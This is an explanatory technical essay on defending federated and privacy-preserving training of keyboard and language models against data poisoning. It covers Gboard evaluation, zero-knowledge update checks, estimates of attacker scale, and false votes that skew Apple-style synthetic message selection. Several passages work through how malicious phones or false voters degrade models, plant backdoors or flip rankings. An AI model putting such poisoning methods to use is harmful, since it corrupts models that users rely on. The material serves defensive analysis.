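Google's main test of a model's quality on real typing needs no trusted data on the server. In federated evaluation, the server sends a model to phones, each phone tests it on its user's own data, and the server combines the results. Wu and colleagues tested each model this way three times in a week, each time for a day on more than 100,000 phones. US accuracy for the combined text was 14.52% and varied by only about 0.03 percentage points between runs, so a drop of half a point would be obvious, which it would not be in a test with a hundred examples.

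A few dishonest phones can barely change this average if the server limits each reported accuracy to between 0% and 100%. If 0.1% of the phones falsely reported zero, the measured accuracy would fall from 14.52% to about 14.51%. However, an average can hide serious harm to a small group, such as Welsh speakers, unless the server also collects results by language. The average also wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger users rarely type.

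A day-long test is too slow to approve each round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports rounds of two to three minutes for Gboard, so a day of training could include 480 to 720 rounds. The operator could use smaller tests during training, keep earlier versions of the model and run the day-long test before release. Google also A/B tests new models on some users. These steps can keep a damaged model from reaching most users, but they don't identify which phones caused the damage.

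### Checking an update without seeing it

The simplest check on a hidden update is to measure its length. Differential privacy already requires the system to shorten long updates, a step called clipping, so that no phone has too much influence. But if phones clip their own updates and secure aggregation hides each update from the server, the server can't detect whether a malicious phone skipped this step.

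A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap by showing the server that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *RoFL* (2021) lets a server verify that each hidden update meets a fixed constraint, such as a maximum length. *TAPAS* (2026) offers similar proofs for a two-server system. These schemes are still developing. *Armadillo* (2025), which also checks hidden updates, points out that RoFL and another scheme claimed privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof.

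*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) goes further and lets the server apply defenses that use trusted data. Each client splits its update into shares and gives one to each of the other clients, which together check the update under the server's supervision.

Suppose a client wants to hide the number 5. It picks a secret slope, say 3, and gives three other clients one share each. The shares are the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 5, but one share reveals nothing about it. If another client hides 2 with a slope of 1, its shares are 3, 4 and 5. Each recipient adds its two shares, and the three send the server 11, 15 and 19. These lie on the line 7 + 4x, so the server learns that the total is 7 but not the separate numbers. EIFFeL uses curves instead of lines, so that a larger group of dishonest clients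 still learns nothing.

The clients use the same kind of shares to verify a proof that an update passes the server's test. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four tests, including a limit on the update's length and Zeno++, which uses trusted data to estimate whether an update would lower the loss. They treated 10,000 examples from each benchmark's training set as public data and used them to set the limits for all four tests. With EIFFeL, the server therefore doesn't need to see individual updates, but it still needs a source of trusted data.

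The server must also publish the test, so an attacker can check in advance whether an update will pass.

Training time and data use are further obstacles. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a round of training took 2.4 seconds on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a round took 20.5 seconds and 132 megabytes of data per client, even after the researchers compressed each update from 273,000 numbers to 10,000, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. If the malicious share stays the same, communication per client grows with the square of the number of clients, so at 1,000 clients each phone would need about 13 gigabytes per round. The model Wu and colleagues used for Gboard is also larger, with 6 million parameters.

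Secure hardware could run more demanding tests. Daly and colleagues describe a design in which phones encrypt their uploads and only approved programs inside protected processors can decrypt them. Outsiders can inspect the programs' source code. Such a program could test every update on trusted data and release only the combined result, much as CrowdGuard does. Daly and colleagues propose the design for privacy and larger models rather than for catching attackers, and they warn that hardware faults could still expose private data.

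Google already uses protected processors to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries, as Sun and Sun report in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (2024). Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* adds that the underlying framework applies to machine learning.

A newer design could prevent testing inside the hardware too. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google has combined protected processors with secure aggregation for analytics, so individual data never appears even inside the hardware. If Google trained models this way, a program in the protected processor would have access only to the sum, and the server would again need a method like EIFFeL to check individual updates.

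### How many phones can an attacker control?

Google may have little need to score updates if attackers control very few phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning has assumed attackers control far too many. With about a billion Gboard installations, an attacker with 25% of clients would control 250 million phones. They consider at most 0.1% of clients (a million Gboard phones) realistic for an attacker who only changes the training data on phones, and 0.01% (100,000 phones) for one who breaks into phones and writes the updates directly.

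They argue that such an attack would be expensive. Buying 100,000 phones at about $25 each would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to keep the malicious software working as the app changed, while avoiding Android's abuse detection. An attacker with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company could reach more phones but could probably also control the server, in which case no test run by that server would help.

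Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at these shares, using plain averaging with no defense. The attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy.

| Task | No attack (%) | Bad data on 0.1% of clients (%) | Bad updates from 0.01% of clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

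These figures don't fully support their conclusion that even plain averaging is highly robust. Bad updates caused losses of 9 to 10 points on two of the three tasks, and elsewhere the paper describes a loss of 3 to 7 points as significant for a real service. The handwriting figures are also uncertain, because a later passage gives losses of about 5 points from bad data and 2 from bad updates, instead of the 2 and 10 shown here.

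The simulations may also understate the danger to plain averaging in larger rounds. They used 25 to 50 clients per round, so if 0.01% of clients were malicious, at most about 0.5% of rounds would include an attacker. With 1,000 phones per round, about 10% would. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack, because a single malicious update can stop a model trained with plain averaging from learning. They measured the highest accuracy the model reached, which doesn't show whether accuracy collapsed later.

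The evidence for a simple defense, limiting the length of each update, is stronger. When the server shortened every update above a fixed length, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 1 point on all three tasks at the realistic shares of malicious clients. Even with 0.1% of clients sending bad updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Limiting length takes about as little computation as averaging and doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Krum, by contrast, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 46.9% without any attackers, because the clients' data differed. Clipping for differential privacy limits length in the same way, so Gboard may already have much of this protection, provided that malicious phones can't skip the step.

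### Replies to the low estimates

Mouri and colleagues dispute the cost argument. Shejwalkar and colleagues include the cost of coordinating a large network of hacked phones, but in the XFED attack each infected phone works alone. Malware could spread through a malicious app or a compromised software update, detect when the phone is taking part in training and alter the model update it sends. Mouri and colleagues cite Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware, as evidence that phones can be infected without users noticing. They don't show that such malware could reach a large share of one app's users and interfere with its training.

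Shejwalkar and colleagues also discuss earlier attacks that register fake clients on emulated phones instead of infecting real ones. These attacks are cheaper, but the server may detect the fakes when it verifies devices. They assume that production systems already protect adequately against fake accounts, so their low estimates apply only to operators who can reliably tell real phones from fake ones.

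XFED's cross-device test had 50,000 simulated clients, with 500 selected per round. On EMNIST, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy by more than 65 points against FLAME, but by less than 6 against FLTrust, which had a trusted root dataset. This supports using trusted data to defend against a large attack. However, 20% of the clients were malicious, which is 2,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for this kind of attack. In a separate test on MNIST, Mouri and colleagues varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%, so even the smallest share they tested was 100 times the realistic figure.

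The low estimates are also weak evidence about backdoors, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy. *TAPAS* describes checks on length as sufficient against poisoning, a stronger claim than those results support.

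## Apple's opt-in devices: choosing synthetic messages by noisy votes

Google's PaLM 2 generated chats for Gboard without access to what users typed. Apple also uses a language model to write sample messages, but users' devices then compare them with the users' own emails to find the most similar ones. Apple described the method in April 2025 in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple Intelligence is its set of generative AI features, such as email summaries. The method is not federated learning, because no device trains a model, but a federated server could use the resulting text as trusted data.

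### How devices choose the messages

The process has five steps:

1. A language model writes a large set of messages on many topics, without any knowledge of users' emails. One of Apple's examples is an invitation to play tennis.
2. The server turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its language, topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices.
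3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
4. The device reports its choice, with noise for differential privacy.
5. The server works out which messages devices chose most often. It can use these directly or vary them for another round, for example by changing "tennis" to "soccer".

Only devices whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics take part, and owners can turn the setting off at any time. The emails never leave the device, which sends only a signal showing which synthetic message was closest to them. Apple learns which synthetic messages were most popular but not which one any particular device chose.

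The noise works as it does for Genmoji, Apple's feature for making emoji from written descriptions. Apple asks devices whether they have seen a particular phrase, and a device sometimes answers at random. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. The post doesn't give the value of ε or the number of devices.

Apple says it can use the selected messages to train models or to test their quality on more representative data. When Apple published the post, it was using the method in beta software and planned to use it for email summaries. It also planned to extend the Genmoji polls to other features, including Writing Tools and Image Playground. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) gives iOS 18.5 as the release. Apple's privacy notice of September 2026 still describes collecting such trends from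 devices that share analytics.

Apple does not present any of this as a defense against poisoning.

### Recovering totals from noisy votes

When each device adds noise before sending anything, the guarantee is called local differential privacy. Randomised response is a simple way to provide it. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) describes a version for any number of candidates. Apple's exact procedure may differ, but the principle is similar.

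Suppose 6,000 devices choose among three messages, about tennis, a parcel and a school meeting. Each device flips a coin and reports its true choice on heads, or one of the three messages at random on tails. The random message can also be the true choice, so a device reports its true choice with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and each of the others with probability 1/6. It is four times as likely to report its true choice as either alternative, so ε = ln 4, or about 1.39.

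If r of n devices report a message, the server estimates the number that truly chose it as

estimate = (r − n/6) / (1/2) = 2(r − n/6)

It subtracts the reports that would arrive by chance, then doubles the rest because only half the devices were told to answer truthfully. The table shows the average result.

| | Tennis | Parcel | School meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True choices | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
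| Reports | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Server's estimates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Any one report reveals little, since a device that reports "parcel" may have chosen something else. In a real poll, the coin flips also make the totals vary. The estimate for tennis has a standard error of about 66, or 2% of the true total. With only 60 devices, the standard error would be 6.6 on a true total of 30, or 22%, and the parcel message would have about a one in six chance of finishing ahead of tennis.

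Detecting rare messages takes many more devices. If only 60 of the 6,000 devices chose the third message, its estimate would have a standard error of 58, so the server could not tell it from a message that nobody chose. With 600,000 devices, the same 1% would be 6,000 devices and the standard error would be about 580, so the server could easily detect the message.

This version also works badly with many candidates. Cao, Jia and Gong recommend it for fewer than 3eᵋ + 2 candidates, which is 14 here. With 1,800 candidates and the same ε, a device would report its true choice only 0.2% of the time. In an alternative they call OUE, the device answers yes or no for every candidate and randomises each answer separately.

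### What a few false voters can do

A malicious device can skip the coin flip and always report the message its owner wants to promote. The server can't detect this, because an honest device might have sent the same report, so the server doubles the false report along with the others. The next table adds malicious devices that all report the school message.

| False devices | Share of all devices (%) | Tennis | Parcel | School meeting |
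|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 4.8 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 600 | 9.1 | 2,800 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 1,200 | 16.7 | 2,600 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

Each false device adds about 1.67 votes to the school message and takes a third of a vote from each of the others, so it narrows the school message's gap with any other message by two votes. Just over 500 false devices are enough for the school message to overtake the parcel message. If the devices lied about their choice but still added the noise, each would narrow the gap by only one vote, so the attacker would need more than 1,000.

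Stronger privacy makes the problem worse. If devices answered truthfully only a tenth of the time, ε would fall to about 0.29 and the server would multiply by ten instead of two. About 100 false devices, 1.7% of the total, could then overtake the parcel message. Cao, Jia and Gong prove that this trade-off between privacy and security holds for all three voting protocols they studied.

The choice of protocol matters even more when there are many candidates. By their formulas, with 1,800 candidates, ε = 1.39 and 0.1% false devices, an attacker could raise one message's estimated share by about 60 percentage points under randomised response, but by only 0.27 points under OUE. Even 0.27 points could move an unpopular message well up the ranking, because the average message has a share of just 0.06%.

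Cao, Jia and Gong also tested attacks on a protocol that finds the most popular items, using one artificial dataset and two real ones. With 5% fake users, they pushed ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets.

Their countermeasures gave mixed results. Against an attack that promoted ten items under OUE, the server could detect almost all the fake users by looking for suspicious patterns in the reports. Under OLH, a protocol in which devices send scrambled short codes, the ten items still gained 43 percentage points in total after the server looked for fake users and adjusted its estimates to add up to 100%.

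*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that no locally private protocol can entirely remove this weakness if devices answer without seeing one another's reports. Strong privacy requires a device's report to depend only slightly on its data, so the server must magnify small differences between reports, including any that attackers create. When the server estimates the shares of d items, the fraction of false users that makes the results useless is roughly ε/√d. With 1,800 items and ε = 1, that is around 2%, although the formula gives only the order of magnitude. Apple only needs to find the most popular items, a task less vulnerable to false users.

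An attacker may need only a few false votes to change a ranking if two candidates are close. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) assumes that attackers can estimate each item's popularity from published results or from a few real users they have compromised. Attackers could then concentrate their false votes on items near the cut-off.

It is uncertain how many false voters an attacker could get. Cao, Jia and Gong cite prices of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account, but Apple polls devices rather than accounts. An attacker would need real devices, or software that Apple's servers accept as real devices, with analytics turned on. Only a small number of devices receive each poll, so the attacker's share of participating devices matters more than how many it controls. As with other volunteers, that share may be higher than the attacker's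 share of all users' devices.

Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that devices run the correct software, or using cryptography so that the server sees only combined or shuffled reports. Each device can then add less noise for the same privacy, and the server needs to magnify the reports less. Apple's post does not describe its protocol in enough detail to show how far the figures in the example apply.

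### PrE-Text: voting through secure aggregation

*PrE-Text*, by Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), uses a similar vote to produce training text. It adapts Private Evolution, a method designed for images. The server sends embeddings of synthetic samples to the clients, and each client counts how many of its own texts are closest to each sample. The client adds a little noise to these counts, and secure aggregation gives the server only the totals.

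The server subtracts a fixed threshold from every total, which removes samples whose votes are mostly noise. It then draws samples in proportion to the remaining votes. It varies them by hiding some words and having a language model fill the gaps. After several rounds, a larger model uses the winning samples from every round as examples to write many more.

Hou and colleagues tested this with 1,250 simulated clients at ε = 1.29 and ε = 7.58. Small language models trained on the synthetic text predicted the next word about as well as, or better than, models trained on the clients with differential privacy. PrE-Text needed one-ninth as many rounds and about a hundredth of the communication per round. However, three of the four private datasets came from C4, the web collection that also supplied the starting samples, though from different parts of it. The researchers also divided those three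 datasets at random, so the data differed much less from client to client than real users' messages would.

With secure aggregation, each client adds only a small part of the total noise, so the server does not magnify individual votes. But the server also can't see those votes, so a malicious client could claim that a million of its texts were closest to one sample. PrE-Text, like FedKT-CSD, does not address malicious clients. The server would need proofs that hidden votes stay within a limit, like those RoFL provides for client updates.

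### POPri: training the writer with votes

PrE-Text discards samples that get few votes. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPri, which also learns from samples that clients scored lower. A language model writes ten samples for each of 1,800 prompts. Each client scores each of the 18,000 samples by its average similarity to the client's own texts, scales the vector of scores to a norm of at most 1, and adds noise. Secure aggregation then combines the clients' noisy vectors.

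For each prompt, the server pairs the highest-scoring sample with the fifth-highest and trains the language model to prefer the first. The researchers found the fifth sample more useful than the tenth, which was often too unlike the clients' text for the model to learn much from it. The second sample's score was too close to the top score, so noise could reverse their order.

They tested POPri on abstracts of biology papers and on speeches from the US, UK and Canadian legislatures, treating each abstract or speech as a client. The table shows how often a small model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly, with ε = 1 for the private methods. The gap is the difference in accuracy between a public model that learned nothing from clients and one trained directly on their data without privacy protection.

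| Training | Abstracts (%) | Gap closed (%) | Speeches (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 60.6 | 0 | 68.4 | 0 |
| Private federated learning, better of two methods | 61.8 | 10 | 69.2 | 13 |
| Private Evolution | 66.3 | 49 | 70.4 | 33 |
| POPri | 68.6 | 69 | 71.3 | 48 |
| Client data without privacy | 72.2 | 100 | 74.5 | 100 |

Hou and colleagues report that POPri closed 68% of the gap at best, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 10% for private federated learning. The accuracies in the table give 49% instead of 52% for the earlier methods, but the ranking is the same. POPri's advantage was smaller on speeches, where it closed about half the gap.

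POPri produces better text than Private Evolution but requires more communication and computation. In a round with 1,000 clients, each client downloads 7 million numbers with POPri, 700,000 with Private Evolution, and 82 million with ordinary federated training of the same small model. POPri's server needs almost four hours of GPU time per round, while Private Evolution's needs about five minutes.

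Running too many rounds also made the text worse. In one run of 20 rounds, the synthetic abstracts resembled the real ones most closely after round seven and then became less varied. The researchers used real validation text to decide when to stop. An operator without such text would have to test each version on users' devices, as Google does with its keyboard models.

### Using the chosen messages to judge updates

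Attackers who vote can't add their own text to the server's test set, because the server writes every candidate. This is a major advantage over collecting messages from volunteers, who might upload poisoned ones. Staff can also read all the candidates without seeing anything a user wrote. False votes can't mislabel a candidate, but the language model could still have learned something harmful from poisoned web text.

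But false votes can leave gaps in the test set. Suppose the server keeps the two most popular messages from the example and uses similar text to test updates to a keyboard model. With 600 false devices, the school message replaces the parcel message, so an update that ruins predictions in messages about parcels might pass. The operator could prevent this by keeping some messages on every topic and using the votes only to decide how many of each to include.

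The attackers' influence can also grow over several rounds. If the server writes variations of the winning messages, false votes affect what it writes next. In POPri, false votes also change the language model. One client that skipped the limit on its scores and sent a list of length 1,000 could outweigh 999 honest clients, and secure aggregation would hide this from the server.

Even honest votes can only identify the best of the available candidates. Hou and colleagues give the example of a client whose texts are all in Spanish when the language model writes only English. The client must still score the English samples, and its votes may reinforce a model that is useless to it. In Apple's Genmoji polls, a device can report that nothing matched, but Apple's post doesn't mention this option for emails. Adding it would show the operator how many users the candidates fail to represent, but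 not which messages would represent them.

A synthetic email whose embedding is close to a real one's may match it in language, topic and length but still lack its slang, spelling mistakes and private jokes. ClipFL's results with generated pictures suggest that such differences matter less for ranking updates than for training a model, but nobody has tested this for text. Neither Apple nor Hou and colleagues used the selected text to score client updates.

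A keyboard model could use the messages as they are, but an email summariser would need a good summary of each one. Staff or another model would have to write these summaries, and staff could write a hundred.

The privacy loss is low compared with collecting messages, and it does not grow as the server tests more updates on the same text. Each new round of voting adds to the loss, and the operator must count it in the total. The method also suits phones, because a device can vote once and never return. But if secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server still needs a way to test them.

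### Real text from users who opt in

Apple has since started asking some users for real text to train its models. In January 2026, Apple stated in *Datasets used for Apple's generative AI systems and services* that it did not train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Apple Intelligence, on users' private data or interactions. Apple repeated this in June when it introduced the third generation of these models.

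That changed in September with iOS 27. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that people who turn on the new Siri can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Sharing lets Apple use their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Miller's observation that Apple already collected this type of data from users who opted in, but had not used it for those models.

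Apple could take trusted data from these interactions, which would be more realistic than anything a language model writes. But users would lose the protection that the voting method gives their emails. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, which covers the earlier version of the setting, allows the company to keep interactions for up to two years, and longer for the small share that staff review. Apple links Siri recordings to a random identifier that changes several times an hour, rather than to an Apple Account. This helps hide who said what, but it would also make it harder to limit how many examples one attacker could contribute.
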